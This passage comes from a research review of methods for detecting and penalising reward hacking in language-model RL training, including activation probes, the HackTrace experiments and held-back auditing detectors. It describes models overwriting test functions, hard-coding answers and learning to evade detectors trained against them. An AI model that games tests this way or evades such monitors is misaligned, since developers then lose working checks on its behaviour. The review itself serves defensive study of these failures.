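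The WebShop results can't settle the question, because the researchers tested only one predictor there, which combined activation scores with uncertainty. Its AUC for bad purchases was 0.596 in Qwen and 0.649 in Llama, but Qwen made only 30 such purchases and Llama only 12. A bad purchase can also be an honest mistake rather than a reward hack.

### Long inputs in a deployed system

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The paper's probes are applied to users' messages, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well probes detect reward hacking, but reward hacking probes should have similar problems with long inputs.

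The researchers trained most of the probes on short inputs. They then tested the probes on attacks hidden in very long prompts full of code, and on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
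| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with more scoring functions | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averages dilute a short attack, just as they dilute a brief hack in a long rollout. A maximum has the opposite problem, since every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless token crosses the threshold with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ tokens does so is

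$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q$ at one in a million, this probability is 0.06% for 600 tokens, the length of the longest turn in HackTrace. It rises to about 8% for 80,000 tokens, the typical length of the coding rollouts that Meek and colleagues studied, and to 59% for 900,000 tokens. Real token scores are not independent, but a detector that relies on its highest scores needs to be tested again before anyone uses it on much longer rollouts.

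A probe that takes the highest average score over a short window is a good compromise, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further experiments. Training on long inputs also helped, but it took 22 times as much compute. No probe was best on every test. The selected one missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while a close variant missed 23%.

### False alarms when hacks are rare

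As the background section showed, most of a detector's alarms can be false when hacks are rare, and this holds even if it transfers perfectly. If a share $\pi$ of rollouts are hacks, and the detector has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

To apply this to Wu and Tang's AUC of 0.97, we can again assume bell curves of equal width. The recall is then

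$$r = \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}) - \Phi^{-1}(1 - f)\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. An AUC of 0.97 puts the centres of the two curves 2.66 standard deviations apart, and a 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold 2.33 above the honest centre. The centre of the hacking curve is therefore 0.33 above the threshold, which gives a recall of about 63%. If 1% of rollouts are hacks, 10,000 rollouts would produce 63 true alarms and 99 false ones.

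The table also includes HackTrace's combined detector, which uses both activations and file features. Its rows use the recall from the main test set and the 0.9% shortcut rate that Jiang and colleagues found with a neutral prompt and read-only tests.

| Detector | Share of hacks | False-positive rate | Hacks caught | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of 0.97 | 1% | 1% | 63% | 39% |
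| AUC of 0.97 | 1% | 0.1% | 33% | 77% |
| HackTrace combined | 0.9% | 1% | 99% | 47% |
| HackTrace combined | 0.9% | 0.1% | 92% | 89% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, more than half of the alarms are false, even if the detector catches 99% of hacks. With a stricter threshold, the combined detector avoids most of these false alarms and still catches 92% of hacks, but the detector with an AUC of 0.97 would miss two-thirds of the hacks.

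The 47% figure takes its recall from rollouts whose prompts encouraged cheating and its hack rate from rollouts with a neutral prompt. It may be too low for read-only tests. Jiang and colleagues ran six other detectors on the neutral-prompt rollouts, with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate on the main test set. Between about 64% and 87% of the alarms were true, because honest rollouts with that prompt seldom scored high. The figure could be too high for editable tests. On those, MultiMax caught 82% of hacks and flagged 3.0% of honest rollouts, so if hacks were as rare as under the neutral prompt, about 20% of its alarms would be true.

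For example, about 2.5% of the ALFWorld agents' next actions were exploits. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest risk predicted from activation scores alone would have caught 68% of the exploits, but only about one in twelve flags would have been correct.

False alarms do less harm if a second check can catch them. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of inputs gave a lower error rate than using either one alone, though the margins of error were wide. For reward hacking, this would work best if the two checks make different mistakes, because a language model that also mistakes an odd but honest solution for a hack won't correct the probe's false alarm.

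### Hacks that remain untested

HackTrace covers only shortcuts that a model can take by writing two files. Its agents couldn't patch the program that runs the tests, exploit a timeout or persuade a language model acting as the grader. Its labels also miss any shortcut that an agent took and later undid. Wu and Tang tested their direction on only one hack, overwriting the test function.

Subtle hacks on tasks without a checkable answer are a larger gap. For example, an agent writing a research summary might leave out a failed experiment because the grader prefers clear conclusions. The School of Reward Hacks experiments come closest to this, since many of their tasks involve ordinary writing. But Meek and colleagues used them to test steering, and the detector that Wilhelm and Kao later reused had been trained on labels that marked which model produced an answer, not which answers were hacked.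 To test a detector on the research summary, someone would have to establish what the agent left out and whether it mattered. Without reliable labels, nobody can calculate an AUC or choose a threshold for such tasks.

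## Whether the score stays reliable when used in training

Wu and Tang also put the shortcut score into the reward, so that rollouts resembling a shortcut get a lower reward and GRPO reinforces them less. If this works, it stops a hack before it spreads. It is also a harder test for the detector, because the score influences the model's next rollouts and the detector has to keep recognising hacks as the model changes. The AUCs in earlier sections come from detectors that had no influence on the rollouts they scored.

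### Turning the shortcut score into a penalty

The method, called Advantage Modification, compares each rollout's direction score $s_i$ with the scores of the other rollouts in its group:

$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\max(\sigma_s,\ 0.1)}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the group's average score and $\sigma_s$ its standard deviation. The minimum of 0.1 stops tiny differences from producing large values of $z$ when all the scores are nearly equal. Only rollouts with above-average scores pay a penalty. It has an additive and a multiplicative version:

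$$r'_i = r_i - \alpha \max(z_i, 0) \qquad\qquad r'_i = r_i\,\big(1 - \alpha\, g(z_i)\,\mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]\big)$$

The function $g(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ rises from 0.5 at $z = 0$ towards 1 as $z$ grows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. GRPO then calculates advantages from the new rewards $r'_i$ as usual.

Suppose eight of a group's 16 rollouts hack successfully and get a reward of 3.5, while the other eight compile but fail and get 0.5. If all the hacks have the same high shortcut score and all the failures have the same low one, every hack has $z = 1$ and every failure has $z = -1$. The table shows the results for a hack.

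| Penalty | Hack's reward | Failure's reward | Hack's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Additive, α = 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Multiplicative, α = 1 | 0.94 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Multiplicative, α = 2 | −1.62 | 0.5 | −1 |

The first two penalties remove more than half of the hack's reward but don't change its advantage, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. With only two reward values in the group, the higher one gets an advantage of +1 whether the gap is 3 points or 0.44. Wu and Tang apply the penalty before this normalisation so that it won't cancel the penalty, but in this group it still does unless the penalty pushes the hack's reward below that of the failures.

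At $\alpha = 2$, the multiplicative penalty makes every rollout with an above-average score lose points for passing, because $g(z)$ is above 0.5 and the factor $1 - 2g(z)$ is therefore negative. At $\alpha = 1$, the factor for these rollouts stays between 0 and 0.5, so a hack still earns more than an unpenalised failure unless $z$ exceeds 1.79. This fits the measured results well, since Phi-4-mini's hack rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when $\alpha$ rose from 1 to 2 and levelled off after that. At the strength Wu and Tang chose, the penalty reverses the reward for hacks, although they describe it as discounting the hacks' advantage.

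Another weakness of the additive penalty is that $z$ shrinks as hacking becomes more common. If four of the 16 rollouts hack, each has a $z$ of about 1.73, and the penalty cuts its reward to 0.04, less than a failed rollout earns. If 12 hack, $z$ is 0.58 and each still earns 2.35. The penalty should therefore be better at keeping a hack rare than at removing one that has spread.

The additive penalty works better when the model also finds correct solutions. If one of the eight failures in the table were a correct program with a low shortcut score, the penalty would cut each hack's advantage from 0.88 to about 0.41 and raise the correct program's advantage to about 3. But Phi-4-mini and Llama rarely solved these problems correctly.

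Both versions work poorly when every rollout in a group hacks, because about half of the rollouts will have below-average scores and keep the full 3.5 points. A fixed threshold would penalise all 16 rollouts.

### How well Advantage Modification worked

The table shows how often each model hacked after training with the loophole open. The two penalties use $\alpha = 2$.

| Method | Phi-4-mini | Llama |
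|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Generation-time suppression | 72.3% | 64.8% |
| Additive penalty | 53.4% | 47.8% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The multiplicative penalty also restored most of the models' ability to solve problems honestly. Without access to the test function, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the problems and Llama 5.1%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for the copies trained with the loophole closed.

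Generation-time suppression removes the positive part of the activation along the shortcut direction while the model generates its rollouts. Wu and Tang suggest that this method does worse because the removal is not part of the weight update, so the model can still learn the hack in another way.

A penalty from a language-model judge came much closer to the shortcut direction's result, with a hack rate of 31.6% for Phi-4-mini. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was prompted only to judge whether the rollout seemed to exploit the evaluator, with no mention of rewriting tests. The shortcut direction's hack rate was about seven points lower, but repeated runs of experiments like this can differ by much more. The stronger argument for the direction is that it doesn't need a call to a commercial model for every rollout.

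Wu and Tang left trained probes out of the comparison because such probes need labelled hacks, so the results can't show whether a general concept makes a better penalty than a detector trained on hacking. They also chose $\alpha$ by measuring Phi-4-mini's hack rate at several strengths, which requires recognising hacks too. The Llama result is a slightly cleaner test because they had already chosen $\alpha = 2$.

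Wu and Tang found little sign that the penalty harms training when there are no hacks to penalise. With the loophole closed, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it. The penalty could have done harm because, in a group without hacks, about half of the correct programs would have above-average shortcut scores by chance, and at $\alpha = 2$ the multiplicative penalty would make their rewards negative. The average correct program would still earn more than the average failure, at roughly 1.1 points against 0.2, so the model could learn, but from a noisier signal.

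### A gap in the description

As the paper describes it, the penalty would have no effect, which complicates the interpretation of these results. The paper states that the score in the penalty comes from the activation at the prompt's last token, which is the same for all 16 rollouts of one prompt. Every $s_i$ would then equal $\bar{s}$ and every $z_i$ would be zero, so both formulas would leave the reward unchanged and Advantage Modification would be ordinary GRPO.

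Elsewhere in the paper, Wu and Tang describe projecting each rollout's own activations onto the direction, which would give scores that differ within a group. The paper doesn't link to code or include a correction that would settle which activations the penalty used. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to know this, because the choice of tokens can change a detector's accuracy considerably, as the comparison of MultiMax with simple averages showed.

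Prompt activations may still matter for reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) found that steering a model's activations on the prompt gave a better combination of low hack rate and high accuracy than steering them on the response. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer hacking or reduce it. The paper proposes constraining how training changes the model's representation of the task. This constraint could use prompt activations because it doesn't need to distinguish between rollouts of the same prompt.

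### Penalising or discarding flagged rollouts

In *Steering RL Training*, the December 2025 project that first used this loophole, Wong, Engels and Nanda compared two ways to use a detector's flags while training Qwen3-4B. A penalty subtracts points from a flagged rollout, while screening drops the rollout so it doesn't affect the weights. They ran each combination of detector and method three times.

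For comparison, the researchers used a detector that ran the real tests and made no mistakes. With this detector, hacking stayed at about 0% under the penalty and rose to 0.9% under screening. Both models also solved more problems than one trained with the loophole closed, which surprised the researchers.

Perfect screening still let some hacking through because the detector counted a rollout as a hack only if the program failed the real tests. Screening therefore kept correct programs that also overwrote the test function. GRPO kept reinforcing the overwriting, and the model began doing it when its programs were wrong too.

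The next penalty used a trained probe, a logistic regression on one layer of the original model's activations, which had an AUC of 0.99 before training began. It kept the hack rate at 0%, and no run contained more than three hacks out of about 51,200 rollouts. The probe classified only 80% of rollouts correctly during training, yet it prevented hacking better than a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time. With the simulated detector, the model learned to hack in one of the three runs, and the average hack rate was 15%.

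The researchers suggest that the probe may respond to something that precedes hacking, but there are simpler explanations. Since almost no rollouts in the probe's runs were hacks, nearly all its mistakes must have been false alarms, on roughly 20% of the other rollouts. The simulated detector had randomly flipped labels, so it also missed about one hack in ten. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a missed hack keeps its full reward, while a false alarm doesn't teach the model to hack.

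Chance is another likely explanation. Across all the detectors, only one penalty run ended with a hack rate above 20%, and it used the 90% detector. A simulated detector that was right only 70% of the time had no such run. One run in three versus none in three is too small a difference to show that the probe has a special advantage.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the detector. The researchers subtracted 3 points, the same amount that a correct program earns on top of the 0.5 for correct formatting. If the detector flags a share $q$ of hacks and the penalty is $P$, a hack earns on average

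$$3.5 - qP$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $P = 3$, this comes to 0.8, so hacking still receives more reward on average than the 0.5 that most wrong programs receive, even though the detector catches nine hacks in ten. The average falls below 0.5 only if $P$ exceeds $3/q$, or about 3.33 here. A penalty of 4 would lower the average to −0.1, but it would also further reduce the reward for correct programs that are wrongly flagged.

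With screening, a detector that flags too many rollouts leaves few to train on, so a handful of missed hacks can dominate the weight update. This happened in a run with the probe, where screening removed more than half of the rollouts. Four screening runs ended with hack rates above 20%, compared with one penalty run. But models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems at the same detector accuracy.

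Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a cheap judge, shows the same trade-off. It was right only about half the time during training but caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. Using it as a penalty still gave some protection, but with screening, two of three runs learned to hack. Both methods clearly reduced the trained model's ability to solve problems.

In the runs that learned to hack, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. The detector may have become worse, but accuracy can also fall because hacks become more common. For example, a detector that correctly classifies 70% of hacks and 90% of honest rollouts has 90% accuracy when there are no hacks and 80% when half the rollouts are hacks. Reporting recall and the false alarm rate separately would distinguish these explanations.

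### HackTrace as a penalty

Jiang and colleagues ran a larger test with Qwen3-8B on problems with read-only tests. They kept the prompt that permits hard-coded answers, so that ordinary GRPO reliably produced a cheating model. Each rollout received 1 point if it passed the visible tests and lost $\lambda\psi$ whether or not it passed, where $\psi$ is the detector's score between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Training lasted 120 steps. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on 60 new problems, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the passing solutions involved cheating.

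Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions were cheats. With a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 2 or 10, HackTrace's activation-based detectors reduced this share to 1–5%. Honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, and more solutions passed the hidden tests.

Weak penalties failed. The next table covers runs in which some training problems had a wrong answer in their visible tests, so the model could pass those tests only by cheating. These runs used the detector that averages token scores with learned weights.

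| Weight λ | Cheats among passing solutions | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The detector worked at the lowest weight, giving cheats an average score of 0.88 and failed attempts 0.16. But with $\lambda = 0.5$, a cheat still earned 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56, while a failure earned −0.08. At $\lambda = 1$ the gap narrowed, with a cheat earning 0.11 and a failure −0.05. Using the scores from those runs, $\lambda$ would have to be above about 1.2 before an average cheat earned less than an average failure. As with Wu and Tang's penalty, the effect depends largely on whether the penalty changes which rollout earns more reward.

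Ranking doesn't fully explain the results, since the models trained with $\lambda = 1$ stopped cheating when training continued to 360 steps. The models trained with $\lambda = 0.5$ cheated more, and over steps 140 to 240 about 95% of their passing solutions were cheats.

The strong penalty also worked on the larger Qwen3-14B, though this result covers only 120 steps. Cheating fell from 95.9% of passing solutions to 4.0%, and the detector's AUC on the model's own training rollouts was 0.993.

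### Which detectors kept working

Jiang and colleagues tried several detectors as penalties with $\lambda = 10$ and continued some of the runs. The table covers steps 140 to 240, except for the AUCs, which start at step 121. Each AUC measures how well the detector still identified cheating among the passing rollouts of the model it was helping to train.

| Detector used as the penalty | Cheats among passing solutions | Honest passes per attempt | AUC |
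|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (MultiMax) | 0.5% | 24.5% | 0.89 |
| Self-report probe | 1.1% | 29.3% | 0.91 |
| 22 file features | 1.2% | 33.3% | 0.98 |
| Word counts | 19.8% | 14.6% | 0.14 |

The word-count detector scores the finished files by the words and word pairs they contain. Its AUC was 0.96 at first but had fallen to 0.14 by step 240, far worse than guessing. On the training problems, 46% of passing rollouts were again cheats. These figures are imprecise because most of the cheats came from a few runs, but the detector had plainly stopped working in those runs.

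Detectors can survive training without reading activations. The file features also read only text, and they held up as well as anything in the table while keeping more honest solutions than MultiMax. This supports the sceptics' view for hacks that leave a recognisable trace in the files. A detector that used only seven of these features, all describing the solution, did worse over the first 120 steps, with cheating making up 10.5% of passes. The amount of information a detector can use seems to matter more than whether it reads text or activations.

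### When the penalty falls on honest work

A detector can separate cheats from honest solutions and still be a bad penalty, because AUC doesn't measure the size of the scores. An earlier self-report probe, trained before the researchers corrected their labels, had this problem. Late in its runs with $\lambda = 10$, only 2.9% of honest passing rollouts scored above 0.5. But honest rollouts scored about 0.2 on average, so the penalty subtracted an average of 1.99 points from their reward, while a pass added only 1.

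Many of those models ended up submitting empty solution files. In ten runs that continued to step 360, the share of empty attempts rose from 41% at step 120 to 90%. Cheating had disappeared, but honest passes had fallen to 2%. Retraining the probe on the corrected labels largely solved the problem, and honest passes then stayed at about 26%. The penalty from learned-weight activation scores took only 0.05 points from honest passing solutions. About a fifth of attempts in its continued runs were empty, and most of those came from a few runs.

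One of Jiang and colleagues' variants resembles Wu and Tang's additive formula. It standardised the self-report score within each group of eight rollouts and penalised only above-average scores. Honest passes fell to 11.9% of attempts over steps 140 to 240 and to 2.7% in the three runs that went further. Because the score is relative, some rollouts are always above average and are penalised, even if all of them are honest. Wu and Tang's method may not fail in the same way, because its penalty was much smaller relative to the reward and it used a different detector. But they trained for a much shorter time, and this result is a good reason to test their method in longer runs.

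### The dispute over training on internal signals

The main argument for training on a detector's score is that the penalty acts before the model has learned to hack. Penalising the first few successful hacks can prevent thousands of later ones, as in the probe-penalty runs in *Steering RL Training*. Computing the score from activations also adds little time. HackTrace added about 0.1 seconds to training steps that took nearly two minutes.

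The main argument against training on a detector's score is that developers may lose the signal they need for auditing. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), which studied hard-coded answers in a realistic coding environment, found that models trained against a detector can learn to evade it. If that happens, a low score after training no longer shows that the model is honest.

If training lowers a detector's recall, an auditor learns less when the detector doesn't flag a model. Suppose that 20% of models hack on some task, and a detector flags 90% of those models and 5% of the others. If it doesn't flag a particular model, the chance that the model hacks falls from 20% to about 2.6%. If training has reduced the detector's recall to 30%, the chance falls only to about 16%, and the auditor may not know that recall has dropped.

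When Baker and colleagues penalized a model's visible reasoning, the reasoning came to look innocent but the hacking continued. A score based on activations might also become unreliable if used in training. Activations might be less vulnerable, though, because a penalty in the reward does not directly specify how they should change. *The Obfuscation Atlas* offers some support for this, since it attributes the activation changes that weaken a detector to drift during reinforcement learning, which happened with or without a penalty. But this drift also means that a detector used for auditing can become unreliable even if nobody trains against it.

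But the same paper also found that a strong enough penalty, combined with a strong enough KL term, can produce honest models. The KL term is a second penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. In HackTrace, the strong KL term was not essential, at least at first. With its weight cut from 0.1 to 0.0001, cheating solutions still made up only 2.8% of passing solutions over the first 120 steps, and 0.3% in the runs that went on to 240 steps.

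Results in another environment were less consistent. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the coding task from *The Obfuscation Atlas* and trained Qwen3.5-4B on it ten times with a self-report penalty and ten times without. With the penalty, two models hacked and another collapsed and solved nothing. Without it, seven hacked and two collapsed in the same way. The penalty helped, but a developer who trained only one model with it could still have ended up with one that hacked or collapsed.

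Some proposals try to improve behaviour without training the original action against the detector. In a July 2025 entry, *a quick list of reward hacking interventions* suggests a correction step. When a monitor flags an action, the developer asks the model to try again without misbehaving and trains only on this second attempt. If the monitor flagged 5% of first attempts before this training, it should still flag about 5% afterwards. A lower rate would be a sign that the training had also changed first attempts. This method keeps the misbehaviour visible but doesn't remove it from first attempts, so it suits systems where a bad first attempt does no harm.

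On present evidence, training against activations looks reasonable for a known hack in a coding environment if the developer has another way to check the result. The successful runs lasted at most 360 steps and used models with up to 14 billion parameters, so a stronger model or longer training might still defeat the same detectors. The case is weaker for hacks that only the activations reveal, because the developer would be training on the only signal that could show whether the training had worked.

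### What a held-back detector can show

One precaution is to keep a second detector out of the reward and use it only for checking. In HackTrace's word-count experiment, the word-count detector gave scores below 0.5 to 339 of 344 cheating rollouts from late in training. An activation-based detector that had played no part in those runs flagged 96% of the same rollouts.

A developer could notice such a gap without labelling anything, because one detector would flag fewer rollouts over time while the other kept flagging many. Reading a sample of the rollouts on which they disagree would then show which detector was wrong. The held-back detector could use file features instead of activations. A detector using the 22 file features scored 78% of those cheats above 0.5, but it also scored 9% of honest rollouts above 0.5.

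Agreement between two detectors is less informative, because both can miss the same cases. In a set of 963 cheating rollouts from several HackTrace experiments, the detector used in the reward gave 109 a score below 0.5. A separate detector, which first translates activations into words, also gave these 109 lower scores, averaging +0.4, compared with +3.4 for the other cheats and −3.3 for honest rollouts. A useful second detector should therefore rely on different evidence. If the first reads activations, for example, the second could examine the files.

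Developers also need to check a held-back detector against known hacks from the current model, since ordinary drift can weaken it. If it flags all of 20 fresh examples, its recall on hacks of that kind is probably above 86%. The detector stays independent only if developers use it sparingly. If they train ten models and keep the one with the lowest held-back score, they are selecting on that score too, which exposes it to Goodhart's law.
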